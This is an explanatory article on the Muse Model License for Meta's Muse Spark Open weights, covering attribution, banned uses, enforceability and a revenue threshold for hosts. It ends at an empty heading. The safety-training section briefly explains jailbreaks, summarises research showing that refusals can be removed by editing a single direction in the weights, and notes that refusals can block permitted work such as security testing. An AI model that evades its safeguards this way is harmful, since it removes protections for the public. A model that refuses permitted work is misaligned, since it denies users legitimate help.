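# License terms and usage restrictions of Meta's Muse Spark Open

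## What Meta released, and what "open weights" means

Muse Spark Open is a large AI model from Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram. On October 15, 2026, Meta released the model's weights for download under its new Muse Model License. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone who has them and the software to run them can use the model on their own machines without going through Meta. The license governs what they may do with the model, and its terms are stricter than the word "open" in the name might suggest.

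### The model

Meta built Muse Spark Open for coding and for agentic work, in which a model completes long tasks by planning steps, using tools and correcting its own mistakes. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists 816 billion total parameters, 42 billion of them active, and a context window of 1 million tokens.

A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, often a word or a piece of one. For example, "unlicensed" might break into "un", "licens" and "ed". The context window is the amount of material the model can take in at once. A million tokens is about 750,000 English words, enough for a whole software project with thousands of files, according to NVIDIA's *Scale Agentic Coding Workflows with Meta's Muse Spark Open* (2026).

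Muse Spark Open has far more total parameters than active ones because it is a mixture of experts, a model that contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Muse Spark Open uses 8 of its 256 experts for each token. To process the word "license" in a contract, for example, it computes with about 42 billion parameters and leaves the other 774 billion idle, and it may use a different eight experts for the next word. The active share is about 5%, more than 8 in 256, because some parts of the network run on every token. The idle parameters still have to stay in memory, since any of them may be needed for the next token.

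The model accepts any mix of text, images, audio and video, and outputs text. Unsloth, a company that makes tools for running and tuning models, has a converted copy called *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, which is in the category for models that take images and text and return text.

Meta published the weights in two formats. BF16 uses 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, so the full set is about 1.6 trillion bytes. *What Muse Spark Open's 816B size means for developers* (Owen, 2026) gives the size as about 1.5 TB, the same quantity in binary units. NVFP4, a format from the chipmaker NVIDIA, uses about 4 bits per parameter, which cuts the size to somewhat more than a quarter of that. This kind of compression, called quantization, can reduce quality somewhat. Meta made the NVFP4 version itself, so users who want a smaller file do not have to rely on someone else's conversion.

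The weights are available on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models, and in the model catalogs of three cloud companies: Amazon SageMaker AI, Google Cloud Model Garden and Microsoft Foundry Models. Companies including Baseten, Fireworks AI, Groq and Together AI also run the model for people who would rather not handle the files.

Meta calls Muse Spark Open the most capable US open-weight model to date, and the claim seems fair, though the model had little US competition. The scores here come from Meta's own benchmark table, as reported by Riley (2026) in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*. On JobBench, a test of AI agents, the model scored 61.8, against 31.1 for Inkling, an American open model from Thinking Machines Lab. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, it scored 76.4, behind three Chinese models, the best of which, Kimi K3, scored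 85. It beat every listed rival at choosing and calling software tools.

Lambert (2026) observes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that Western open-weight models attract far more users than Chinese models of similar size and performance. If that pattern holds, many people who could have used a slightly better Chinese model will soon come under Muse Spark Open's license.

### Downloading a model and being allowed to use it

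A license is permission to use a work, given by whoever holds the rights to it, usually with conditions. For example, a photographer might license a picture to a newspaper for one printing and keep the right to sell it elsewhere.

"Open weights" means that anyone may download a model's trained parameters, whatever uses the license allows. Muse Spark Open is an open-weights model. The term "open source" refers to the license itself, which must let anyone use, study, modify and share the work for any purpose, according to the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that reviews software licenses. PyTorch, the software library that Meta created for building AI models, is open source, so a weapons maker and a hospital may use it on the same terms.

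Muse Spark Open does not meet that standard. Lambert notes that every user must agree to an acceptable use policy, which by itself rules out use for "any purpose". Riley reports that military and critical infrastructure uses are prohibited.

A company that writes targeting software for an army can download the same working 1.5 TB model as a student, from the same page, even though it has no right to use the model in its main business. The license very likely lets the student use the model for free, but they probably don't own a machine that could hold it.

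Mixpeek, a company that sells indexing and retrieval software, notes in its guide to the Muse models that Meta has gated the files on Hugging Face. Users must therefore log in and agree to Meta's conditions before they can download them. The gate becomes less effective once copies circulate, as Unsloth's already does. But that copy is still labeled with the Muse Model License, so Meta's terms accompany the files. Similarly, Meta's license for Llama 3.2, an older model, bound anyone who used or distributed the files, whether or not they had clicked "I Accept".

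Lambert expects many users to ignore the license and Meta to enforce it only against egregious violations. He may well be right, and a hobbyist can rely on that, but a company whose customers or investors will ask to see its licenses has to follow the license as written.

People can also use the model without downloading it, through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. A travel website, for example, could send a customer's question to a model over an API and show the reply. A company offers a hosted service when it runs the model on its own servers and sells or gives others access, as Together AI does with Muse Spark Open. The license treats companies that host the model differently from those that use it through an API. Riley reports that a company selling the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its revenue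 passes $20 million in 12 months.

### From closed to open, April to October 2026

Meta had for years been the best-known American publisher of open-weight models, through its Llama family. On April 8, 2026, it launched the first Muse Spark without releasing the weights. The model was Meta's first in a year and the first product of Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division it had set up nine months earlier. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the launch a pivot away from the open-weights strategy. But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote the same day that the Muse family would include "new open source models", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

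On August 10, Meta published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that it had distilled from Muse by training it on the larger model's outputs. Hugging Face (2026) welcomed Glimmer as the work of "the OGs of open source LLMs", and the model was in fact open source, released under the standard Apache 2.0 license. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief of AI, said at the time that the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then the current version, would follow. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reported this as a promise that 1.2 would "also go open source".

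The weights followed two months later. *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by Meta's PyTorch team, identifies the released model as version 1.2 and adds that Meta gave it further safety training. Meta did this because it can place filters around a model it serves from its own computers, but a downloaded model arrives without them. In the model card, the page of documentation that accompanies the files, Meta still recommends that users add their own guardrails.

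Muse Spark 1.3 was already out by then, so some observers suspected that Meta had released a version of it damaged by safety training. Lambert thinks the model is much more likely to be 1.2 with safety tuning that lowered its score by one point on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many benchmarks. That fits both the PyTorch post and Wang's promise. The license was a surprise, at least to anyone who had taken "open source" literally or assumed that Glimmer's terms would carry over.

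### What Meta has explained

In its announcement, Meta gives general reasons for releasing weights. It cites "the freedom to run advanced models wherever, including at home", with a pair of Apple desktop computers as an example, and presents open releases as one way safety research advances. Meta does not explain why a model family that launched as closed in April was suitable for open release in October, or why it used Apache 2.0 for Glimmer but not for the larger model.

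Wang told Bloomberg that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons but wants to keep offering good open alternatives, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). The timing is consistent with his explanation, because Meta had unveiled two stronger closed models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, only days before the October release. By October 15, Muse Spark was no longer its best model. This explains the change of course reasonably well, but it doesn't explain the new license.

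Others have proposed commercial and legal motives. Constellation Research thought in August that Meta was responding to the surging cost of running AI models and to businesses' desire for more control over the ones they used. Kitson connects the release to the European Union's AI Act, Article 53 of which spares open-source models some documentation duties. But by Kitson's own account, the exemption covers "truly open-source models" that pose no systemic risk, and a model whose license bans some uses and sets a revenue threshold seems unlikely to qualify. Apache 2.0 would have been the obvious choice if Meta had wanted the exemption.

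### How Meta and the press describe the license

In its announcement, Meta describes the license in a single sentence, saying that the weights come with "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free". "Limited commercial terms" could mean that there are few commercial conditions or that the terms restrict commercial use. "Many developers" implies that some developers will not get the model for free.

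Meta's language is looser in the PyTorch team's post, which calls the model "a top open source choice for safety" a few lines after naming the Muse Model License. That description is wrong by the Open Source Initiative's definition, and a reader who relied on it alone would misunderstand what they were allowed to do.

The press was more careful. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade paper, headlined its report by Chen (2026) *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*. The Straits Times (2026) put "open" in quotation marks in its headline, *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition*, which may signal doubt or may only mark the term as Meta's own. Lambert, the harshest of them, says the license contains nearly every restriction he has criticized in open models over the past few years, and he considers it the thing most likely to hold the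 model back. Riley is more neutral and starts with the benefit to developers, who pay no fee to adapt the model or ship it inside their own software.

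## What the license allows, requires and forbids for every user

Developers can use Muse Spark Open for free if they display a notice and follow Meta's rules on what they do with it. We have not checked the exact wording of the Muse Model License, so this section relies on clauses reported by named writers. Their reports agree where they overlap, but some everyday cases depend on definitions in the license itself.

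### What users may do

Meta's announcement suggests that the license grants broad rights. It encourages home use, recommends that developers tune the model further with TorchTitan, a PyTorch tool for training large models, and invites anyone who has "built or published something" with the model to share the result. A software company could therefore train the model on its own code and sell the resulting assistant. An announcement isn't a license, but Meta would have trouble suing people for doing what it publicly invited them to do.

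Users can probably also share copies of the files. Unsloth publishes a copy converted to GGUF, the format used by llama.cpp, a program for running models. Meta lists both llama.cpp and Unsloth among the software that runs Muse Spark Open, so it evidently expects people to share converted copies.

Several standard terms remain unchecked, and a business would want to read them before it built anything:

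- **Patents.** Permission to copy a model does not always include permission to use patented methods in it. Apache 2.0, the license Meta chose for Glimmer, grants patent rights expressly.
- **Outputs.** A company that uses the model to write code needs to know that Meta claims no rights in that code.
- **Warranty.** Free licenses almost always disclaim responsibility for defects. If an agent running on the model deletes a customer's database, the company that deployed it should expect to bear the loss.
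- **Later changes.** Meta may or may not be able to change the terms for people who already have the weights. Anyone who downloads the model should save a dated copy of the license with the files.
- **Termination and governing law.** These terms determine what happens after a breach and which courts' rules apply.

*Muse Spark Open* (Fernandez, 2026) advises companies to have a lawyer check their intended use before development begins. This is sensible for a company about to build a product on the model but excessive for someone trying it out for a weekend.

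### The attribution notice

The license requires a visible "Built with Muse Spark Open" notice in every product, according to Aleinikov's *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3* (2026) and Digital Matters' *Muse Spark Open* (2026).

In a simple case, providing the notice takes almost no effort. For example, a company selling a tutoring app that runs on the model can put the words on a screen its customers see. A line in the source code would not be visible, and a line on the company's website would not be in the product, so neither is safe by Aleinikov's account.

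The notice is more of a burden for companies that sell software under other companies' names. Suppose a small firm supplies a chatbot to banks that each present it as their own. The banks' customers and the firm's competitors would learn from the notice which model the chatbot uses. Some banks might object, so the firm should raise this before signing a contract.

The notice requirement is less clear for internal tools. If a law firm runs the model on its own servers to search old case files, and only its staff use it, the tool may not count as a "product", since the word ordinarily suggests something offered to others. But a license can define it more widely. The firm could avoid the question by putting the notice on the tool's login page.

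The duty to credit the model with "Built with" more likely covers products that run Muse Spark Open than products whose code it helped write. A game studio, for example, might use the model to write code for a game that does not contain the model or send it any requests. "Built with" could describe that game in everyday English, but crediting the model in everything it helped write would be very hard, since a few lines of generated code can end up in dozens of programs. The studio should still check whether the duty applies.

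A company that uses the model through Together AI's API may never have accepted Meta's license, but its contract with Together AI could still require it to follow Meta's terms. The company should read both the contract and the license, and should not assume that only the host is responsible for the notice.

Anyone who shares the weights themselves should also include the license, and a label like Unsloth's may not be enough. The exact requirement has not been checked, but the usual practice is to include the full license text and leave Meta's notices in place.

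### Forbidden uses

The license reportedly bans military uses, uses in critical infrastructure such as power grids and water supplies, and anything that Meta's acceptable use policy prohibits. When a license incorporates such a policy, breaking the policy also breaks the license, even if the two are separate documents. The full list of banned uses for Muse Spark Open has not been checked.

The bans are easy to apply to a missile guidance system but harder to apply to an organization that does many kinds of work. An electricity company, for example, might want the model to answer customers' billing questions and to help decide which power lines to switch off in a storm. A ban on *operating* critical infrastructure, the form Meta used in its Llama 3.2 policy, would cover only the second use, while a ban that applied to the whole sector would cover both.

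Similarly, a navy hospital that wanted to summarize patients' notes would be a military user doing medical work. Riley describes the ban as one on uses, which favors the hospital. Still, the hospital has good reason to ask Meta for written confirmation, because it would otherwise be relying on one word in a summary.

Any limits by country are also unverified. This matters most in Europe, because Meta withheld the multimodal Llama 3.2 models from companies based in the European Union, and Muse Spark Open is also multimodal. Fernandez, writing for a web agency in Paris, discusses the model as an option for small and midsize businesses. This is some evidence against a European ban, but a weak basis for a European company's decision.

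### The age statement

Meta says the model is not intended for anyone under 18, according to Digital Matters. This statement does not appear in Meta's announcement, so it may well come from the model card.

Going beyond Meta's stated intended use does not by itself breach the license, but it does mean ignoring a warning. If a school built a homework tutor on Muse Spark Open outside that intended use and the tutor gave a child dangerous advice, the school would find it harder to blame Meta, and a parent's lawyer would point out that the school had ignored the warning.

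The stated age limit would become binding if the license or the acceptable use policy repeated it as a condition, so the school would need to check both documents. Even then, Meta would find the limit harder to enforce against a 16-year-old using the model at home than against the school, because minors in the United States can usually back out of contracts they have made.

### Can Meta enforce the terms?

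Fernandez warns that downloading the weights does not remove contractual risk, which is right for a company that accepted the license. How much Meta could do about a breach is less certain and depends on whether it relies on contract or copyright law.

A contract binds the people who agree to it. Someone who logs in to Hugging Face and accepts Meta's conditions has very probably made a contract, since US courts routinely enforce terms that users must click to accept. But a person who copies the files from a friend's hard drive may not have agreed to anything. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a US appeals court refused to enforce terms that users could easily have missed when downloading a free program.

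Even if a user had agreed to the license, Meta would usually have to prove that the breach caused it a loss. Meta could point to the fee it would have charged a large hosting company that skipped the required agreement, but it would struggle to show any loss from a hobbyist leaving out the notice. A court can also order someone to stop, but Meta would first have to find out about the breach, and a model running on private servers sends nothing back to Meta.

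Copyright would give Meta a stronger claim, but it might not cover weights. If Meta does hold copyright in the weights, anyone who copies them needs the permission that the license grants, even if they never agreed to the license.

US copyright protects original work by human authors. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court held that an ordinary telephone directory did not qualify, however much labor had gone into it. Training a model also takes enormous labor, but an algorithm, not an engineer, sets the 816 billion weights. The best counterargument is that people choose the design and the training data, and that copyright protects machine code even though a program produces it. But machine code is a direct translation of what a programmer wrote. Weights are much further from anything an engineer at Meta wrote, so the case against copyright seems stronger.

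If copyright does apply, whether breaking the license counts as infringement depends on the type of clause. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a dispute over free software for model trains, an appeals court held that ignoring a license's attribution conditions can be copyright infringement. That supports Meta's ability to enforce its notice requirement through copyright. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), which concerned a program that played World of Warcraft automatically, another appeals court held that breaking a rule about how to use software is not necessarily infringement. Meta's ban on military use looks more like the rule in that case.

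If copyright does not apply, Meta can still rely on its contracts, but a defendant could argue that federal law overrides, or preempts, them. Under this argument, a company should not be able to use a contract to create something like a copyright where Congress provided none. US courts have disagreed about preemption. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one appeals court enforced a license that barred commercial use of a telephone database, even though it assumed that copyright did not protect the listings. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), another appeals court rejected a lyrics website's attempt to enforce its terms against copying lyrics that it did not own. The first court's approach is much more favorable to Meta, which is one reason the governing law clause matters.

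In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) apply these arguments to AI and conclude that weights are largely not copyrightable and that the legal force of AI licenses is questionable. They think bans on building competing models are probably even weaker than bans on harmful use. When they wrote, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce such terms, though some had suspended users' accounts. They argue that legislatures should decide which uses of AI to forbid, and they accept that weak licenses leave developers with fewer ways to prevent misuse.

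Contractor, McDuff, Haines and colleagues (2022) are more optimistic about licenses in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*. They argue that developers can set enforceable conditions on how people use software and models, and that this is better than choosing between full openness and secrecy. Their argument is most convincing for established companies, which have lawyers and assets and often follow terms that no court has tested. It does little to show that a license would stop someone already planning a crime.

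Meta has some options short of a lawsuit. In 2023, after the weights of the first LLaMA model leaked, Meta sent the code-sharing site GitHub a copyright notice against a tool for downloading them. It could send similar notices about copies of Muse Spark Open, and a website may well remove a file without deciding whether the copyright claim is correct. Hosts can also cut off customers who break the rules. But if Meta terminated the license of someone with their own copy, the model would keep working. The termination would matter only if a court would enforce it or the user's customers cared about it.

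### The safety training

Unlike the license, Meta's added safety training changes what the model does, so the model may refuse any user's request for help with something dangerous. Meta reports "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and says the model met the release thresholds in its Superintelligence Scaling Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. The announcement includes no refusal rates and refers readers to the model card for detailed results.

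Aleinikov sums up the safety results as "Fewer Jailbreaks, More Refusals". A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse, for example by presenting a request for a poison recipe as part of a novel. Refusals are useful when a request is harmful, but they can also block legitimate work. For example, the model might refuse to help a security team test its own network, even though the license allows that work.

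The model may also help with a use that the license forbids. An engineer at a water company might ask it to write code that opens a valve when the pressure rises. The license may well forbid using that code to run the water supply, but the request looks like ordinary programming, so the model is unlikely to refuse. Its help therefore doesn't show that the license permits the use.

People who have the weights can also try to remove the training. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso, Syed and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models and found that a single pattern of internal activity controlled refusals in each one. When they edited the weights to suppress it, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests and lost little of their other ability. The largest of those models had 72 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as Muse Spark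 Open, and Meta may have made its safeguards harder to remove. Even so, a developer who plans to offer the model to the public should follow Meta's advice and add separate guardrails, such as a filter that checks each request before it reaches the model.

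## When a company needs Meta's permission to offer the model as a service

Riley reports that a company needs a separate agreement with Meta if it sells Muse Spark Open as a hosted service and its gross revenue has passed $20 million over a 12-month period. A supermarket chain with $2 billion in sales can use the model to plan deliveries without an agreement, because it isn't selling the model. A two-person startup that sells API access doesn't need one either if its revenue is below $20 million.

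Meta gives no figure in its announcement. Riley's summary states the threshold and the activity it applies to, but leaves out key definitions, such as what counts as a hosted service. A company near the threshold should check the license for them.

### What the threshold measures

Gross revenue is everything a company earns from sales before subtracting costs. A host that sells $21 million of computing and spends $25 million on chips and electricity loses money but is still over the threshold. Money from investors isn't revenue, so a startup that has raised $50 million and sold $5 million of services has $5 million in gross revenue.

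It is less clear whether the $20 million threshold applies to all of a company's revenue or only to revenue from Muse Spark Open. Riley refers to a company that has passed $20 million and doesn't tie that money to the model, so all revenue probably counts. A cloud company with $25 million in sales would then need an agreement with Meta, even if only $500,000 of that came from the model. Counting all revenue is also the safer assumption, because a company that wrongly counts only its revenue from the model ends up in breach, while one that wrongly counts everything only contacts Meta unnecessarily.

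"Over a 12-month period" most naturally means any 12 months in a row, so a company could need permission even if it never makes $20 million in a calendar year. Suppose a host sells $7 million in the first half of 2027, $11 million in the second half, $11 million in the first half of 2028, and $8 million in the second. Its annual totals are $18 million and $19 million, but it sold $22 million between July 2027 and June 2028. Riley doesn't say whether a company still needs permission if its revenue later falls.

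Selling the model as a hosted service triggers the clause. A university with a large budget that lets outside researchers query the model for free isn't selling it in the ordinary sense, but licenses often treat giving access the same way as selling it, so the university should check before it opens the service to the public.

A company already over the threshold should sign with Meta before its service starts, because Riley mentions no grace period and the company would have no permission to offer the model without an agreement. It should also plan for a possible refusal. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a license, which Meta could grant or refuse at its sole discretion. If the Muse license works the same way, a large host can't simply pay a standard fee and go ahead.

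### Companies that sell access

A startup with $5 million in revenue that sells API access to Muse Spark Open does not need an agreement with Meta. It is plainly selling a hosted service, but its revenue is only a quarter of the threshold, even if all of it counts. Ordinary investors shouldn't change this. A venture capital fund with a 15% stake doesn't control the startup, and contracts that add up the revenue of related companies usually do so only where one controls another. The startup still has to follow the rest of the license, including the attribution notice.

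A host whose annual revenue grows from $18 million to $22 million needs an agreement, but it may not notice when it starts to need one. Suppose it earns $1.5 million a month in 2027 and about $1.83 million a month in 2028. Its revenue for the previous 12 months reaches exactly $20 million at the end of June 2028, and it passes the threshold in the first days of July. It would pass in November if the threshold applied to revenue since January 1, and on December 31 if it applied only to completed calendar years.

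Few companies calculate their revenue for the past 12 months every day, so a growing host could easily pass $20 million in July and not find out until September. It would be wise to contact Meta well before it reaches that threshold, perhaps at $15 million. By $20 million, its customers will have built products on its service and switching the model off would hurt them, which Meta would know when it set a price.

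The Llama 3.2 license was more lenient toward growing companies. It applied its user limit only to the month before the model's release, so a company that passed the limit later didn't need Meta's permission. Riley reports no such fixed date for the Muse threshold. The license of Kimi K3, a Chinese rival, reportedly has a similar revenue threshold, so a host may not avoid such a restriction by switching models.

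### Companies that use the model in their own work or products

An engineering firm with $30 million in revenue wants to run the model on its own servers so that its staff, and nobody else, can use it to search old designs. The firm's revenue is over $20 million, but the clause doesn't apply because the firm isn't selling the model to anyone. Renting the servers from a cloud company shouldn't change this, since the firm would still be the only user.

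The answer could change if the firm belonged to a group and charged its sister companies for access, because one company would then be selling a hosted model to another, even though the money stayed within the group. Many licenses exempt such sales. Riley doesn't mention an exemption, so a firm that plans to charge its sister companies should check the license for one.

The hardest of these cases is a software company with $30 million in revenue that puts the model inside a product. Riley reports that developers pay no fee to ship the model inside their own software, which suggests that the company doesn't need an agreement. But most software companies now run their products on their own servers and customers log in over the internet, so the customers are, in a loose sense, using a hosted model.

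The clause probably doesn't apply to an accounting program that uses Muse Spark Open to explain why an invoice doesn't match a payment. It would be strange to say that the company "sells the model as a hosted service", because its customers are buying accounting software. They can't send the model whatever they like, and many of them won't know or care which model it is.

The model's size supports this reading. Very few customers own machines that can hold 816 billion parameters, so developers who build the model into a product will nearly always have to run it for their customers. If every online product counted as a hosted service, the permission to ship the model inside software would be almost useless to a company over $20 million. Meta might have intended that, but it would be odd.

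The argument gets weaker as customers gain more freedom in how they use the model. Suppose the company adds a chat window where customers can ask for anything, from a tax summary to a wedding speech. It is still part of an accounting program, but it resembles what a host sells. If the company then gives customers an API key that lets their own programs send requests straight to the model, it is selling a hosted service, and with $30 million in revenue it needs an agreement. Where the line falls between the invoice checker and the API key depends on how the license defines a hosted service.

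A company can also put the model in its product without running it, by paying a host such as Together AI for each request. This seems safer, because the host sells the model and needs Meta's agreement, unless the company merely resells the host's service under its own name. In that case, Meta could fairly say that the company is selling the model too.

### Small subsidiaries of large groups

Suppose a subsidiary with $3 million in revenue sells API access to Muse Spark Open, and its parent company has $4 billion in revenue. It is unclear whether the clause applies, because that depends on the meaning of "company" in the license. The law normally treats a subsidiary as a separate company. If the license doesn't define the term differently, only the subsidiary's $3 million counts, and it doesn't need an agreement.

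The license very likely addresses affiliates, which usually means companies under common control. The Llama 3.2 license counted the users of products made available by the licensee "or Licensee's affiliates". Without such words, any large cloud company could set up a new company with no revenue, host the model there and avoid the clause for as long as the new company stayed small. Meta's lawyers have closed this loophole before, so the subsidiary should assume that its parent's $4 billion counts unless it finds terms in the license that exclude it.

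A $3 million subsidiary of a big group would then need Meta's permission to offer the model as a service, even though an independent competitor six times its size would not. This seems harsh on a small team that gets no help from its parent company, but Meta can't easily tell such a team from one set up to avoid the clause.

### The companies hosting the model

In its announcement, Meta names seven companies that offered the model over an API on the day of release: Baseten, Fireworks AI, Groq, Modal, Nebius, OpenRouter and Together AI. Its list of "Hosted Inference Partners" at the end of the announcement leaves out Groq and Nebius. Inference means running a trained model.

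The shorter list might contain only the companies with a formal partnership, or Meta might have forgotten to update it. The other two probably still need an agreement. Nebius, for example, had revenue of more than $100 million in 2024, so if Riley's account of the clause is right, it needs Meta's permission to sell the model, whether or not Meta calls it a partner.

Nebius also has other business with Meta. Kitson describes it as a Dutch company that receives substantial investment from Meta. At least some of the money is payment for services, since Nebius announced in November 2025 that it would supply Meta with about $3 billion of computing capacity over five years. Depending on Meta for that much income puts Nebius in a poor position to negotiate a hosting fee, but Meta needs the capacity and has reasons to stay on good terms with Nebius.

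OpenRouter is a more unusual case because it mostly passes customers' requests on to other hosts and keeps a fee of around 5%. In 2025 it said that customers were spending at a rate of more than $100 million a year through its service. At 5%, its share would have been about $5 million. OpenRouter was therefore over $20 million if "gross revenue" meant everything customers paid, but not if it meant only the part OpenRouter kept. Under US accounting rules, a business that only arranges a sale generally records just its commission as revenue, but a license can define revenue differently. It is also debatable whether OpenRouter sells the model at all if another company runs it.

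Meta's announcement treats Amazon, Google and Microsoft differently, listing their model catalogs only as places to download the weights. Customers can typically use these catalogs to run a private copy of the model on rented machines. It is unclear whether renting someone a machine counts as selling them the model, but these companies are so large, and deal with Meta so often, that they have probably settled the question with it directly.

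Meta has not published the details of its agreements with any of these hosts, including fees, contract length and any limits on what hosts may charge. The hosts probably received the weights before the public did, since they needed time to get a model of this size running by October 15. Meta could have asked for terms in return for early access, even from a host small enough not to need permission.

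Customers accept the host's terms, which may be stricter than Meta's. Hosts set their own rules on use and limit how many requests a customer can send. They also commonly require customers to agree to each model's license, as Amazon did with Llama on Bedrock, its service for using models over an API. A customer of any host should therefore expect Meta's banned uses to apply.

Customers who chose an open model to keep their data away from Meta may want to ask what their host reports to Meta. If a host owes Meta a share of its sales, it has to report those sales. A monthly total would reveal nothing about a hospital that uses the service. A list of customers would show that the hospital uses it, and the text of the hospital's requests would give Meta the data the hospital wanted to keep from it. There is no evidence that Meta receives customers' requests, and a host would have trouble selling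 to hospitals if it did. A hospital can still get the host's answer in writing before it sends any data.

### Why Meta wants an agreement

Meta almost certainly wants a share of the money that hosts earn. It had such arrangements for Llama, though it didn't advertise them. They became public through *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit in which the novelist Richard Kadrey and other authors accused Meta of training Llama on pirated books. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a newly unredacted filing in which the authors' lawyers said that Meta "shares a percentage of the revenue" that companies hosting Llama earned from its users. The filing did not identify the hosts.

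The news surprised some people because Zuckerberg had written in July 2024 that selling access to AI models was not Meta's business model. Taking a share of another company's sales isn't quite the same as selling access, but the difference is small. But in July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2, Zuckerberg had told investors that if companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google were going to resell the model, Meta should get "some portion of the revenue".

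The Llama license gave Meta little power to insist on this, because only a handful of very large companies needed its permission. A specialist host such as Groq could offer Llama without asking, so any money it paid Meta would have been for something else, such as early access or technical help. The Muse threshold is far lower in practice. A host needs to buy or rent many expensive chips to serve a model of this size to the public, and a company that can afford them will often have $20 million in revenue already or reach it soon if the business goes well. Meta therefore now has a veto over most hosts, whose goodwill it previously needed.

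The clause fits Wang's expectation that developers will start small and then "scale up their usage". A developer can test the model for a few dollars through a host, or for nothing on their own hardware, and Meta charges nothing at that stage. If the developer's product succeeds, they buy more from the host, and Meta can take a share of what they pay. The developer never has to sign anything with Meta, even if the product earns $100 million a year.

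Meta also has its own business to protect. *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.1* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the company added a paid tier for developers in July 2026 as it looked for ways to earn money from its AI. If Meta had released version 1.2 without restrictions, any large host could have sold a recent Muse model in competition with Meta without having paid to train it. The agreement lets Meta decide which large hosts can do this and what they pay.

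### Who benefits and who pays

The best argument for the clause is that Meta pays to train the model and hosts don't. Hosts that copy the weights for free can charge less than Meta, which gives Meta less reason to release the next model. Charging large hosts, while letting hobbyists, researchers and ordinary businesses use the model for free, is one of the least burdensome ways to deal with this. A closed model would be worse for nearly everyone, including the hosts.

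Meta's income from hosting would be small by its standards. If hosts sold $1 billion of access to Muse Spark Open in a year, which would be a great success, and Meta took 20%, it would receive $200 million. In January 2026, Meta told investors it expected to spend at least $115 billion that year on data centers and other capital projects. The hosting income would cover less than 0.2% of that. It could still help the people inside Meta who want to keep releasing weights, because they could point to it when others asked what the releases were for. It would not pay for the next model, and Meta has not promised to spend it on that.

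The main argument against the clause is that it weakens price competition. When many hosts sell the same open model, customers can usually switch between them by changing a few lines of code, so hosts have to keep their prices close to their costs. Giving Meta a share of revenue adds to those costs. If a batch of work costs a host 80 cents in chips and electricity and Meta takes 20% of revenue, the host has to charge a dollar to break even, which is 25% more than it would without the fee. All the large hosts face the same problem, so none of them can easily undercut the rest. If Meta charged them different rates, it could also decide which of them had the lowest prices.

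Small hosts don't have to pay, which gives them an advantage and should limit how far prices rise, but they can't grow much without losing that advantage. Suppose a host with $19.9 million in revenue, $4 million of it from Muse Spark Open, is offered a new contract worth $200,000. Accepting would put it over the threshold. If Meta then took 20% of its income from the model, the host would owe $800,000 a year, four times what the contract brings in. It would do better to turn the customer away or stop offering the model. Meta could avoid this by charging only for sales above the threshold, and it may do so in its agreements, but nothing in Riley's summary suggests that hosts can count on it.

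The cost to users depends on Meta's rate, which isn't public. Few customers will notice a rate of 2%, but at 30% many will choose another model, and Meta will earn little from the ones who stay. The Chinese open-weight models therefore limit what Meta can charge, particularly for coding, where several of them score higher. Customers who can't or won't use a Chinese model, such as US government contractors, have few American open-weight alternatives of similar quality, so they are the most likely to pay Meta's share.

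## How the terms compare with other model licenses

For an ordinary business, the Muse Model License is stricter than the licenses of GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models that compete with Muse Spark Open. Meta requires a notice in every product and bans some uses, while the Chinese licenses ban no legal uses and require only very large products to display anything. The Muse license is more lenient than Meta's Llama licenses toward companies with huge numbers of users, but much stricter toward companies that host models. Apache 2.0, the license of Muse Glimmer, has none of these restrictions.

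### Llama and Apache 2.0

Meta wrote a new license for each generation of Llama but kept most of the terms. The *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) is typical. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users could not host the model, or even use it internally, without Meta's permission. Everyone else could use it for free if they displayed "Built with Llama" and followed an acceptable use policy. The notice could appear in the product, on a related website or in the documentation.

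Llama's acceptable use policy banned military uses, operating critical infrastructure, fraud, and passing off the model's output as human work, among other things. But in November 2024, Meta said that US defense agencies and their contractors could use Llama. It could make the same exception for Muse Spark Open, so it would be reasonable for an American defense company to ask.

Meta also relaxed its rule on outputs. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licenses forbade using the models' outputs to improve other language models. From Llama 3.1 on, the licenses allowed this, but developers who released the resulting model had to start its name with "Llama".

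Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, had the most restrictive terms for Europeans. Its use policy kept Llama 3.2's ban on licensing multimodal models to people and companies based in the European Union, and the ban covered all of Llama 4 because every model was multimodal. Europeans could still use products that others had built. For example, a Berlin company could buy an American chatbot that ran on Llama 4, but it couldn't download the model and build its own.

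Apache 2.0 is a general software license that the Apache Software Foundation published in 2004. It lets anyone use, change, sell and host the work. People who pass on copies must include the license, keep existing notices and mark the files they changed. Anyone who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent loses the patent rights that the license grants. The license has few other conditions, so a company could host Glimmer for a billion customers or use it in weapons without telling Meta.

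### Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3

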